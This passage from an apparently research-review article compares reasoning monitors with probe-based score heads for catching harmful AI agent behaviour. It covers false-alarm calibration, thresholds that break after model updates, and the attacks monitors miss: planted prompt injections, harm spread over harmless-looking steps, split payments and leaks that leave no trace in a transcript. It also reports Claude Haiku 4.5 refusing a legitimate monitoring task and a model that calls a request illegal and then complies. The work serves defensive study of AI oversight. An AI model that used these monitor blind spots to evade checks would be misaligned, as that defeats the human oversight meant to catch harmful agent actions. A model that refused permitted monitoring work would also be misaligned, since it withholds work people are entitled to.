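| Probability of the label | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Stated confidence had zero recall on five of the nine test sets without reasoning and on four with it, probably because models give only a few different numbers. If more than 1% of the harmless texts share the highest stated score, no threshold can keep the FPR to 1% and still catch anything. Reasoning made the stated numbers more useful, but they still performed far worse than the direct label probability.

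Averaging the scores from the two modes sometimes worked better than either mode alone. On CovidQA, a hallucination test, QwQ-32B had a recall of 26.6% when it answered directly, 70.6% when it reasoned and 79.2% with the average. Reasoning helped there because its false alarm rate was only 2.4% at the default threshold. Averaging added little on the safety tests, where it changed recall for the five ordinary language models by between −3.1 and +1.3 points compared with answering directly. An operator who averages the scores also has to run the reasoning every time.

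An easier remedy is to tell the model to answer "unsafe" only if it is at least 90% certain. On one test set, this raised QwQ-32B's recall when it reasoned first from 21.5% to 40.1%, although answering without reasoning still did better overall.

In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on the same GuardReasoner examples, one with the written reasoning and one without. Training separate models avoids the doubt about Chegini and colleagues' tuned model. The F1 scores, which combine recall with the share of alarms that are correct, were almost identical, at 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. In a separate comparison at a 1% FPR, a small classifier without reasoning caught 44.8% of harmful texts and a reasoning model caught 10.1%. Those two models had different architectures, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

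Na also generated the reasoning several times for each text and found that the majority verdict changed in only 5% of cases. In such a model, the reasoning mostly justifies a verdict the model would have reached anyway. But both studies use the same training data and overlapping test sets, so Na's results are not a fully independent confirmation.

### Does this hold for agent transcripts?

There are good reasons to doubt that the result carries over to agents. Most of the texts in both studies are short, and Na found that reading only the first 512 tokens was enough to match a reasoning model. The models are also small, and the ones Chegini and colleagues used date from 2024 and 2025. Deciding whether a prompt is harmful rarely takes several steps, but an agent monitor may have to follow a file or a permission through a long log, which a single pass can't always do. Na expects reasoning to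 help with this kind of task, where the verdict depends on combining several rules or looking things up.

Ferrao and Kumar (2026) ran the closest test on agent transcripts and found almost no difference. They gave an untuned Qwen3.5-9B the same transcripts and had it answer in four ways. The table shows the mean partial AUROC on their six benchmarks, with recall at a 1% FPR in brackets.

| Score used | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
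|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.698 (50.3%) | 0.692 (48.7%) |
| Stated score from 0 to 10 | 0.486 (23.9%) | 0.666 (31.4%) |

The pattern matches Chegini and colleagues' results for frozen models. Reasoning barely changes the answer probability, and it improves a stated score without closing the gap. The coarseness of stated scores can't fully explain the gap here, since rounding the answer probabilities to one decimal place lowered performance by only 0.014. Ferrao and Kumar suspect that a score from 0 to 10 mixes how confident the monitor is with how serious the behaviour would be.

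The reasoning in this test was brief. It added only 6% to the cost, and output tokens normally cost at least as much as input tokens, so the analyses can't have averaged much more than 500 tokens for transcripts of nearly 9,000. That is too short to keep a running table of a long log. The result shows that a short rationale from a small model doesn't improve the ranking, but a longer analysis might.

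For tuned monitors, the evidence comes from models that Aditya Sinha and colleagues trained on agent transcripts. These models learned to write what they observed, the case for the agent's innocence, the case against it and a conclusion, followed by a score from 0 to 10. Ferrao and Kumar compared them with the answer probabilities of the same models before any training, which is the diagonal move from the start of this section:

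| Model | Tuned, reasons first | Frozen, answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.684 | 0.618 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.831 | 0.839 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.841 | 0.919 |

The smallest model did worse after the move, the middle one did about the same and the largest did better. This fits the evidence that small models need tuning most. It doesn't prove that reasoning harmed the largest model, because Sinha and colleagues' monitors also have to state a score, which the previous table shows is a handicap. They also don't get the written definition of harmful behaviour that prompted models receive.

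The 4-billion-parameter model allows a more careful comparison because Ferrao and Kumar also tuned it to answer directly. Before they reduced its numerical precision to save costs, the direct version scored 0.792 on average, 0.108 more than the version that reasons. But they trained it on a stronger model's probability for each transcript, which contains more information than a yes-or-no label. With plain labels, the direct version scored 0.716, a lead of only 0.032, which the stated score could explain. These results on agent transcripts show no sign of a benefit from reasoning, or of the collapse it caused in the tuned Llama classifier.

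None of these tests includes transcripts above 28,000 tokens, a limit that removed 650 of the 1,500 from SHADE-Arena. When Kimi K3 answered directly, its partial AUROC on the remaining transcripts fell from 0.663 for the shortest quarter to 0.499 for the longest. Ferrao and Kumar did not test whether reasoning would have reduced that drop.

Outside researchers can't easily repeat the comparison on the strongest models. Among the leading American laboratories, only OpenAI lets users of its current models see token probabilities, and only with reasoning switched off. GPT-6 Astra doesn't allow that, so Ferrao and Kumar could not score it.

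## Why can a good score still make a poor alarm?

AUROC measures how well a monitor ranks harmful cases above harmless ones. An operator also has to choose a threshold, decide what counts as one case, and deal with every alarm on a harmless run. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports that, across four combinations of monitor and dataset, 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms from established agent safety monitors were on safe runs. In deployment, where harmful runs are much rarer than in these datasets, the share would probably be far higher.

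### Many chances to fire

A monitor that judges a run step by step can raise a false alarm at any step. Suppose it flags a harmless step with probability $p$, so it stays silent with probability $1-p$. If the steps are independent, it stays silent through all $n$ steps of a harmless run with probability $(1-p)^n$. The probability of at least one false alarm is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, works this out for a false alarm rate of 5% per step:

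| Steps in the run | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless runs with a false alarm | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

To keep the false-alarm rate for a whole 20-step run at 5%, the operator would have to lower the rate per step to about 0.26%, and the stricter threshold would reduce recall.

Real steps aren't independent, because they share a task and much of their text. If only $p$ is known, the rate for the run can be anywhere from $p$ to $np$, capped at 100%. It equals $p$ if the monitor flags either every step of a run or none, and $np$ if it never flags more than one step in the same run. For ten steps at 5%, the range is 5% to 50%.

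Agent runs probably fall below the independent figure, because false alarms tend to cluster. If an agent comes across a password and leaves it alone, the password stays in the context, and a head that reacts to passwords may fire at every later step. The Iris probe's results point the same way. It flagged 0.8% of the chunks in harmless transcripts. At 20 chunks per transcript, roughly the average in its training data, independent false alarms would have affected about 15% of those transcripts, but the probe flagged only 5.4%. (The harmless transcripts may also have been shorter than average.)

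Since the amount of clustering varies, the operator has to measure false alarms on whole runs. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, count a safe output as a false alarm if any step crosses the threshold, and choose the threshold on that basis. Their false alarm rates stayed within the chosen limits on maths solutions and on conversations with people trying to elicit harm. *ConfGuard* (2026) compares two ways of setting thresholds in a monitor for agents that plan machine maintenance. With a target of 5% and thresholds set on separate time windows, the monitor escalated an average of 9.8% of a clean machine's windows in one test. Thresholds set on whole machine histories met the target.

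An alarm can also come too late to help, and recall over whole runs doesn't reveal the delay. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of predicting that an agent will fail its task, with thresholds meant to flag 10% of successful runs. On three of the four benchmarks, two older methods caught 81% to 100% of the failing runs, but only just before the runs ended.

### How many harmless runs a threshold needs

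Suppose an operator scores $m$ independent harmless runs and sets the threshold at the highest score, so that only a higher score raises an alarm. The threshold is too low if more than a share $\alpha$ of all harmless runs would exceed it. That can happen only if none of the $m$ runs came from the top $\alpha$ of harmless scores, which has a probability of at most $(1-\alpha)^m$. To keep this risk at or below $\delta$, the operator needs

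$$(1-\alpha)^m \le \delta, \qquad\text{or}\qquad m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

For a 5% false alarm rate with 95% confidence, both $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are 0.05, and the formula gives 58.4, so the operator needs at least 59 harmless runs. A 10% rate requires 29 runs and a 1% rate requires 299. The 0.05% rate of the live classifier mentioned in the first section would require 5,990.

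With more runs, the operator can use a lower threshold. If the threshold is the $r$-th highest of $m$ scores from harmless runs, the true false alarm rate is, with 95% confidence, no higher than the 95th percentile of a Beta$(r,\,m-r+1)$ distribution. With 100 harmless runs, that limit is 4.7% for the second-highest score and 8.9% for the fifth-highest.

The runs have to be independent, so ten attempts at the same task count as one. They also have to come from the same distribution as the runs the monitor will judge.

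Schirmer and colleagues also use a weaker guarantee, which limits the false alarm rate only on average over the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. By their formula, 19 harmless runs are enough for a 5% limit, but the threshold an operator sets from one such sample may well produce a false alarm rate above 5%.

Neither guarantee covers recall, which can be low at a certified threshold. *CURA* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that operate a computer. The monitor adds up signs of trouble from step to step and subtracts a constant each time, so the effect of one odd step soon fades. With a threshold certified for a 5% false alarm limit, recall was 28.2% and the actual false alarm rate was 2.4%. With a 20% false alarm limit, recall was 60.6%.

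### Gao's audit of four settings

Gao used this calibration method to test whether monitors with a good AUROC also make good alarms. Two of the four settings don't involve agents. One uses McKenzie and colleagues' data on high-stakes conversations, and in the other, the monitor predicts whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request.

The AgentDojo benchmark tests agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a tool result. Before the agent's next action, the monitor predicts whether the agent will carry out those instructions. In ST-WebAgentBench, the monitor predicts whether a web agent will fail its task in a customer-management program.

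In each setting, Gao compared a monitor that uses only the visible text with one that uses activations and one that combines the two. The text monitor included predictions from a 14-billion-parameter language model in every setting except the high-stakes conversations. The table shows false alarms and recall as percentages, at thresholds chosen on separate data.

| Setting | Monitor | AUROC | False alarms, 5% limit | Recall, 5% limit | False alarms, 10% limit | Recall, 10% limit |
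|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | Text | 0.940 | 0.3 | 37.8 | 5.0 | 66.6 |
| | Combined | 0.957 | 0.7 | 64.2 | 2.3 | 74.2 |
| Refusals | Text | 0.899 | 4.7 | 61.3 | 11.8 | 74.1 |
| | Combined | 0.935 | 2.4 | 71.9 | 9.1 | 78.2 |
| AgentDojo | Text | 0.786 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 20.0 | 57.9 |
| | Activations, last token | 0.803 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 18.7 | 52.6 |
| | Combined | 0.799 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 20.0 | 57.9 |
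| | Activations, mean | 0.922 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.5 |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Activations, last token | 0.874 | no threshold | – | no threshold | – |

On AgentDojo, the monitor that averages the activations had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 harmful cases when false alarms were limited to 5% of harmless cases. This would happen if, for example, 8 of 100 harmless cases scored above all the harmful ones and the other 92 scored below them. The harmful case would score higher in 92% of pairs, so the AUROC would be 0.92. But any threshold low enough to catch a harmful case would also flag those 8 harmless ones, and the limit allows only 5 false alarms.

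Two other things contributed to the zero. The AUROC of 0.92 is for single attempts, while the recall is for cases of up to ten attempts at the same task. Gao counts a false alarm if the monitor flags any attempt in which the agent ignored the planted instructions, so in nearly every case the threshold has to be above the highest score among those attempts. The threshold was also stricter than necessary. None of the 75 cases with a harmless attempt triggered an alarm, even at the 10% threshold, so a lower one might have caught more.

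The other three AgentDojo monitors erred in the opposite direction, raising too many false alarms. Thresholds meant to give a 10% false alarm rate gave 18.7% to 20.0%, or 14 to 15 of the 75 cases. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the last-token monitor would have had a 0.17% chance of raising 14 or more false alarms, so the test cases must have differed from the calibration cases. The text monitor did just as badly, so this problem isn't specific to monitors that read activations.

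For ST-WebAgentBench, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration, fewer than either limit requires. The monitor therefore had no valid threshold and never raised an alarm. Gao rightly doesn't count this as a false alarm rate of zero.

The AgentDojo test had only 38 harmful cases, fewer than the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance, so Gao labels the result as insufficiently supported. The ten attempts make it a stress test for systems that retry tasks, so it doesn't estimate how a monitor would do on a single attempt. When Gao recounted using only the first attempt, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 harmful cases at the 5% threshold with no false alarms. The test also covered only one kind of attack and one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model.

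In the two settings without agents, adding activations raised recall at the 5% threshold by 26 percentage points for high-stakes conversations and by 11 for refusals. Gao concludes that a good AUROC doesn't establish that an alarm works, but does not conclude that activation monitors generally fail.

A change that improves the alarm can lower AUROC. Gao retrained the refusal probe to focus on the highest-scoring harmless requests. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the 10% threshold rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. The same approach lowered recall at the 5% threshold from 71.9% to 57.4%, so this result shows only that AUROC and recall at a given threshold can move in opposite directions.

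### When the backbone changes under the head

A threshold can also stop working when the developer updates the model whose activations the head reads. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the underlying model with a newer version and kept the same probes and thresholds.

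In 18 combinations of model update and dataset, AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, but the false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of them. In the worst case, updating Mistral-7B from its base version to its instruction-tuned version raised the rate from 1.01% to 15.12%.

AUROC doesn't reflect this kind of failure because it depends only on the order of the scores. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the order stays the same but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. If the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed, a threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. Raising all the scores by 1.3 standard deviations would increase the false alarm rate to about 15%.

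Updates can also lower the scores. After the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the false alarm rate fell to about a twentieth of what it had been, but recall also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%. An operator who saw only the false alarm rate might mistake the update for an improvement.

Eight of the ten increases were among nine tests that replaced a base model with a new version, usually an instruction-tuned one. The other two were among nine tests that mostly updated models already tuned to follow instructions. Shire and Kim also formatted the prompts differently for the two groups, so the type of update may not explain the gap. All the models had at most 9 billion parameters, and the inputs were prompts rather than agent transcripts.

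A simple repair is to run stored harmless prompts through the updated model and reset the threshold, which needs no new labels. When Shire and Kim did this, the average false alarm rate in the nine tests with most of the failures returned to within 2% of its target value. Resetting the threshold doesn't necessarily restore recall. For the base Mistral model's update, recall was 35.1% after the reset, compared with 39.6% before the update.

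A monitor-side head avoids this failure if the operator never updates the backbone, because the same transcript then produces the same activations and practically the same score. When Shire and Kim ran identical weights on two types of GPU, the false alarm rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value. An agent-side probe doesn't avoid the failure, because every new version of the agent is also a new backbone.

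However, a new agent may write longer messages or use different tools, and its harmless runs may then score higher on an unchanged monitor. Gao's AgentDojo thresholds failed in this way, even though the model, the probe and the threshold were all fixed. The operator needs harmless runs from the new agent to detect the problem, because an unchanged monitor gives old transcripts the same scores as before.

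### Which of these problems reasoning monitors share

A reasoning monitor that gives one score to a whole transcript has only one chance to raise a false alarm. If it judges every step or chunk, false alarms add up just as they do for a head. The main difference is that a head uses little enough compute to run at every token. Both need the same calibration, because the bound holds for any kind of score.

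Replacing the model behind a prompted monitor can be worse than replacing a score head's backbone. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of three open models score machine-learning research proposals. One Qwen update made scores about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient, which a new threshold could largely correct. Mistral-Small 3.2 still wrote specific comments on each proposal, but it gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so no threshold could separate them.

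An operator who runs an open model can avoid such changes by keeping the same weights, whether or not it uses a score head. An operator who uses a company's hosted model may not control when it changes. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared successive hosted versions on essay grading and found that some updates made the models stricter and others made them more lenient. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes regularly rescoring a fixed set of human-labeled examples, so that any change in their scores must come from the judge.

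Ties are mainly a problem for monitors that state their scores. With these monitors, so many harmless runs may share the top score that no threshold can meet a strict limit on false alarms. The operator could then review only some of the tied runs. If 3% of harmless runs have the top score, reviewing a random third of all runs with that score would cut false alarms to 1%, but it would also miss two thirds of the harmful runs with that score.

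A finer scale helps less than one might expect. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to rate chatbot answers from 0 to 100 without reasoning first. The models used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible scores and strongly favoured multiples of five. Two answers tied about as often as they would on a scale with 7 to 10 equally used levels. The prompt also matters. *Monitoring Untrusted Cyber-Offense Agents* (2026) found that removing descriptions of score ranges from the prompt made much lower false alarm rates possible.

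Gondara and colleagues suggest averaging the possible scores, each weighted by the probability the model assigns to it. This would break most ties, but it requires access to token probabilities. It may also work less well after written reasoning. Chegini and colleagues found that such reasoning can push those probabilities towards the extremes even when the verdict is wrong.

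## Which kinds of attack are frozen features likely to miss?

A head trained on frozen features can catch an attack only if the backbone computes the relevant evidence and the head has learned to use it. The failures researchers have measured most often are in what the head learns. Heads pick up cues that merely accompany harm in their training data, then misjudge unfamiliar transcripts. Theory also suggests that heads will struggle with attacks that require tracking a changing state or working out what code does, but no published test has tried them on such attacks. Written reasoning probably helps in those cases. It can't help when the transcript contains no evidence, although a probe on the agent itself sometimes can.

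### Harm spread over steps that look harmless alone

Some attacks consist of requests that would each be acceptable alone, so the monitor needs evidence about the whole sequence. Kramár and colleagues' rolling-attention head, which picks out the worst short passage, missed about a quarter of their multi-turn attacks. *NeuroFilter* (2026) describes probes that stop agents from revealing private information, and finds that probes for single messages don't carry over directly to long conversations. It addresses this by tracking how the activations drift from turn to turn.

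Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, tested a similar idea on six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Their monitor, DART, reads the agent's activation $h_i$ at the last token before each new message or tool result. It projects each change in the activation onto a direction $u$ that separates harmful from harmless runs, and adds up the results:

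$$A_t = \sum_{i \le t} (h_{i+1} - h_i)^\top u = (h_{t+1} - h_0)^\top u$$

The intermediate terms cancel, so the sum depends only on the latest activation and the starting one. DART is therefore a linear probe on the latest token's activation, measured relative to a fixed starting point. The head itself accumulates nothing, so it can work only if the backbone has already combined the earlier steps.

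In the MT-AgentRisk benchmark, every user request moves the run closer to harm. DART caught all the harmful runs, but it also flagged 12% of the harmless ones on average, far too many for most operators. In ASEval, only 1.8 of the 6.7 messages and tool results in an average run contain harmful instructions. A simple version of DART, which uses the difference between the average harmful and the average harmless change as its direction, caught only 7% to 40% of these attacks, with an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.71.

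The simple version failed because harmless changes add up too. Activations shift as a run gets longer and as the agent switches between tools, and a few harmful messages can't outweigh those shifts. In an offline check on two of the models, the sum peaked at the first message in all 40 harmful runs, although the first harmful instruction usually came several messages later. When Wang and colleagues removed the main directions in which harmless runs vary, AUROC rose to between 0.90 and 0.98. DART then caught 60% to 85% of the attacks without a false alarm on this benchmark.

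So frozen heads measurably struggle with sparse harm in long runs, but a developer can largely fix this without changing the backbone. These results come from an agent-side probe, however, and no language model judged the same runs for comparison. The nearest evidence on language models concerns attacks spread over several pull requests (proposed code changes). *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) cites a study by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland in which attackers could still evade monitors that were simply shown more of the history. Adding a monitor that recorded suspicious links between the pull requests reduced the share of gradual attacks that evaded detection from 93% to 47%.

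### An action that is wrong only because of a distant instruction

The login in the billing example is harmful only because of the user's ban. A backbone has enough layers to connect the login to the ban, but a frozen one has not been trained specifically to record that connection in a form the head can read. Nobody has tested score heads on this kind of attack in isolation, so their weakness here is an inference. Measurements do exist for prompted language models.

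In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested seven Claude models on a SHADE-Arena task in which an agent reads a user's emails to find out what she owes her friends, and then pays them. They lengthened the transcripts to more than 50,000 tokens, mostly by adding irrelevant email and file searches. Each harmful run has a harmless version that differs only in the violation. The monitor rates every run from 1 to 5, and the main measure is the difference between the average ratings of harmful and harmless runs.

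The table describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with a single general prompt on the four kinds of violation.

| What the monitor has to do | Example of a violation | Gap between harmful and harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve a detail | The agent pays an address one letter away from the one the user gave | Shrinks to almost nothing as the transcript grows |
| Track who holds a role | The user asks to pay the logistics lead, a file names Jake, and the agent pays Olivia | Small at every length |
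| Add up payments | The agent makes three smaller payments in place of one forbidden large one | Shrinks to almost nothing as the transcript grows |
| Apply a restriction | The user allows spending only on the resort, and the agent uses dining funds | Small at every length |

In transcripts above 30,000 tokens, monitors sometimes rated harmless runs as more suspicious than harmful ones. On split payments, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to give a rating in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on transcript length, because it treated the monitoring task as a request to help with money laundering.

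The length result for split payments is less certain than the others. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues found that inserted noise made up more than half of the longest transcripts for the other three violations but only 6% for split payments, so the decline may have a different cause.

The gap largely returned when one model call extracted the relevant facts into a ledger and a second call judged the run from the ledger alone. Beyond 50,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.5's gap then exceeded 1.5 points for most of the violations. All seven models applied restrictions better, although the weakest, Claude Haiku 3.5, improved little on the more complex tasks. The ledger also ended the refusals, but it sometimes described split payments so neutrally that the second call missed the problem.

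It is hard to tell how much of this gain comes from the ledger itself. Each violation had its own extraction prompt, which named the facts to look for. The general prompt stated that actions without explicit authorisation are not suspicious, which is close to an instruction to ignore some of these violations. A general prompt with a better definition of harm might have achieved part of the gain without a ledger.

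*Classifier Context Rot* shows more clearly how length alone affects language models. Its test transcripts contain a single harmful action, such as disabling a firewall, which a monitor can recognise without knowing about an instruction from much earlier in the transcript. When the researchers put 800,000 tokens of harmless coding work before such a transcript, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed the action 2 to 30 times as often as they did without it.

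The same experiments give some of the best evidence that reasoning helps on long transcripts. The prompt required the verdict on the first line, so a model could reason before answering only if it had a separate thinking phase. With 500,000 tokens of harmless work before the attack and 100,000 after it, a model without that phase caught only 5% of the attacks. Opus 4.6 with extended thinking missed more attacks than it did on short transcripts, but far fewer than the model without a thinking phase.

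More thinking didn't always help. GPT-5.4 gained nothing from a larger budget when all the harmless text came first, and Opus 4.6 didn't use the larger budget. Checking the transcript repeatedly during the run also helped, because the monitor could then see a harmful action while it was still recent. A score head that reads every token gets this benefit automatically. The study tested only short attacks, so its results can't show how reasoning monitors handle harm that depends on passages far apart.

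### States to track and code to work out

The tracking test in *Paranoid Monitors* needs only one lookup, from a role to a name. Following five accounts as they swap roles is harder. Without written reasoning, small networks lost track of such changes in long sequences. This is the main reason to expect a frozen head to miss this kind of attack, though no one has tested it on agent transcripts.

A reasoning monitor should do better if it writes down the state after each change, though it can make mistakes. For structured logs, an ordinary program can replay the changes more reliably than either monitor. The developer can then add the result to the transcript, where even a score head may be able to use it.

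The same argument applies to code or data whose effect the monitor has to work out. Suppose a script goes through a table of dates and exceptions to choose which backups to delete. No line of the script looks harmful, and whether it deletes the wrong backups depends on the table's contents. To find out, the monitor has to trace the script's steps, each of which can depend on the previous one.

There are no measurements for this kind of attack either. The closest evidence is Wiryadi's tests on vulnerable Python functions, where frozen probes ranked more pairs correctly than the same models did after written reasoning. That result is a reason not to expect a head to fail on all code. But a reviewer can often recognise a vulnerable function from familiar patterns, such as a missing check, without working out what the function does to particular data. The risk is greatest when the code looks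 ordinary and only its result is harmful. Running the script in an isolated copy of the system and giving the monitor the output would help both designs.

### A policy or attack that the head never saw in training

A head learns whatever separates the examples in its training set, which may not be the harm itself. The Iris probe, for example, was trained on a single attack campaign and did much worse on transcripts from other sources.

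In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) show how easily this goes unnoticed. They trained linear probes on six open models to detect instructions that an attacker had planted in a tool result. The usual test takes harmful examples from the moment the agent reads the planted text and harmless ones from other moments in the same runs. A classifier given only seven numbers about the conversation, such as its length and the current step, reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on this test. The probes scored 0.97 to 1.00, so the test can't show whether they detect the attack or just recognise when attacks tend to happen.

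Kale and Vishwanath then built two harder comparisons. A clean twin is the same moment in the same task without the planted text, and a look-alike puts the attack's formatting around a harmless notice. They also trained a second set of probes with both among the harmless examples. The table shows the median percentage of cases the probes flagged at a threshold of 0.5, in applications from the training data and in new ones.

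| Test case | Usual training, known applications | Added examples, known applications | Usual training, new applications | Added examples, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80 | 17 | 70 | 6 |
| Harmless look-alike | 98 | 11 | 94 | 10 |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90 | 33 | 82 | 15 |
| Attack without its formatting | 98 | 96 | 95 | 58 |

Better examples removed most of the false alarms, but in new applications the improved probes missed 42% of the attacks that lacked the usual formatting. Much of this depends on the threshold. When Kale and Vishwanath set it on normal traffic from the training applications, the improved probes caught 82% of the attacks that had fooled the agent in new applications, and the usual probes caught 80%. When they set it on the new application's own traffic, the improved probes caught 74% and the usual probes caught 87%.

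Activations do not cause the shortcut. A simple classifier that counts words in the tool result also flagged 81% of the look-alikes in known applications, and only 4% after training with the added examples. In new applications, when its threshold was set on local traffic, it caught 87% of the successful attacks, compared with 74% for the improved probes. With the threshold carried over from the training applications, it caught only 38%, less than half as many as the probes.

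Other studies have found heads relying on wording. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for malicious prompts relied on instruction phrasing and trigger words, and did poorly when malicious and harmless text no longer differed in these patterns. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that removing the most telling words lowered the AUROC of such probes from 1.0 to below 0.10.

An AUROC below 0.10 is far worse than chance, so harmless prompts nearly always scored higher than harmful ones. The edited prompts must still have differed systematically from the others, and the probe scored that difference in the wrong direction. The result shows that the probe depended on those words, but not that the activations contain nothing else.

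*Structured but Silent* (2026) is evidence that frozen features contain more than surface wording. Its probes identify which kinds of capability a user's request calls for. On 220 test requests with misleading wording, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B was fully right in 60% of cases, compared with 39% for a word counter and 37% for a classifier based on sentence embeddings (vectors that summarise a sentence's meaning). Misleading wording still made the probe much less accurate, as it was right in 94% of ordinary cases.

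A prompted language model seems better placed to deal with a new rule, because an operator can describe the rule in words. This doesn't help much when the monitor needs to know the habits of a particular model, as Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues found on nine tasks about interpreting written reasoning. They compared GPT-5.2, which reasoned before answering, with trained probes and a word-frequency classifier. On unfamiliar data, the trained methods did better on six of the nine tasks.

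In one task, the monitor reads part of Qwen3-32B's reasoning on a maths puzzle and predicts whether the model will stop within the next 100 tokens. Ivanova and colleagues resampled the continuation 50 times to get reliable labels, and balanced the examples by length so a monitor couldn't succeed just by measuring it. Probes trained on subjects other than mathematics still had an AUROC above 0.90. GPT-5.2 did worse than guessing. It predicted that Qwen would stop in at least 93% of cases, when the true share was half.

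Qwen often rechecks an answer many times before it stops, and labelled examples teach a classifier what the last check looks like, whereas GPT-5.2 had at most a handful of examples. The word-frequency classifier also did well across the tasks, which suggests that much of the evidence was in the text and GPT-5.2 made poor use of it. Ivanova and colleagues caution that they tried only one model, at medium effort and with a few prompts. GPT-5.2 also did as well or better on several of the other tasks. The results concern short predictions about a model's behaviour and include no harmful agent runs, but they are still a good reason not to assume that reasoning always generalises better than a trained head.

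### Behaviour that leaves no trace in the text

Sometimes a harmful run and a harmless run produce the same transcript. In Xu's example, a service stores records for several customers. A user asks for a delivery address, and the reply contains a plausible one. If the address belongs to another customer, the reply is a serious leak, but nothing in the transcript shows this.

For such cases there is an exact limit. Let $P_1$ and $P_0$ be the distributions of harmful and harmless transcripts, and let $A$ be the set of transcripts that a monitor flags. Balanced accuracy (BA) is the average of recall and the share of harmless transcripts that the monitor lets through:

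$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac12\big[P_1(A) + 1 - P_0(A)\big] \le \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1)$$

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of transcripts. If the distributions are identical, TV is zero and no monitor can beat 50%, however capable it is and however long it reasons. All nine language models that Xu tested performed at chance in this condition.

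The models also did badly when the evidence was obvious. In another condition, the leaked value always had the wrong type, such as a blood group in place of an address. A 20-line program caught every leak, but the models averaged 60.9%. Adding one instruction, to check whether the value suits the field, raised the average of seven models from 58.9% to 83.8%. Like the ledger results, this suggests that a specific instruction can matter more than a stronger model. These monitors had room for only a short verdict, so the experiment doesn't show how they would do after longer reasoning.

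When the text holds no evidence, the operator has to supply some. One option is to change another customer's data, repeat the request, and see whether the reply changes. Given both runs and an explicit rule for comparing them, the models averaged 90.0%. When asked only to imagine the second run, they averaged 50.4%, and the value they imagined matched the real one in 1.2% of cases.

Even the full comparison became unreliable in long sessions for two of seven monitors. As sessions grew from 2 to 64 turns, Mistral-24B and Qwen2.5-72B lost up to 39 percentage points and ended barely above chance, while the other five stayed level or improved. All seven monitors gave brief verdicts without written reasoning, and results on short sessions did not predict which two would fail. An operator therefore needs to test its chosen monitor at the session lengths it expects.

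An agent-side probe can get around the limit because it doesn't depend on the text alone. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave reasoning models harmful requests and predicted from their written reasoning whether the final answer would comply or refuse. Such reasoning can mislead a reader, as when one model called a request illegal and then gave the instructions anyway.

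A linear probe on the model's activations predicted the outcome better than readers of the same reasoning did. The table shows F1 scores for detecting refusal in one 7-billion-parameter model.

| Monitor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, prompted | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| ModernBERT, trained on the text | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |

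In a smaller test of 60 examples, the probe also beat seven computer science students and GPT-4.1, which had the same 100 training examples in its prompt. Students who had studied the training examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they learned to rely on irrelevant features such as length.

ModernBERT learned from labels too, so training alone doesn't explain the probe's lead, though ModernBERT is also much smaller. But for two other reasoning models, the best text classifier matched or beat the probe at ranking cases, measured by area under the precision–recall curve.

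*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar lead with more recent models. Its probes, which take the maximum of each feature over the prompt and the reasoning, had an AUROC of 93.4% to 97.2% across seven reasoning models. The best of three language models that judged the written reasoning reached 75.0% to 87.8%. The probes were trained on labelled outputs from the monitored model, while the judges were only prompted.

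The most relevant cases here are those in which the reasoning looked safe but the answer was harmful, which made up 3% to 12% of samples. At a false positive rate of 5%, the probes of Chrabąszcz and colleagues caught roughly 40% of them. That is a real gain, because the text gives a reader little evidence in these cases, but the probes still missed more than half.

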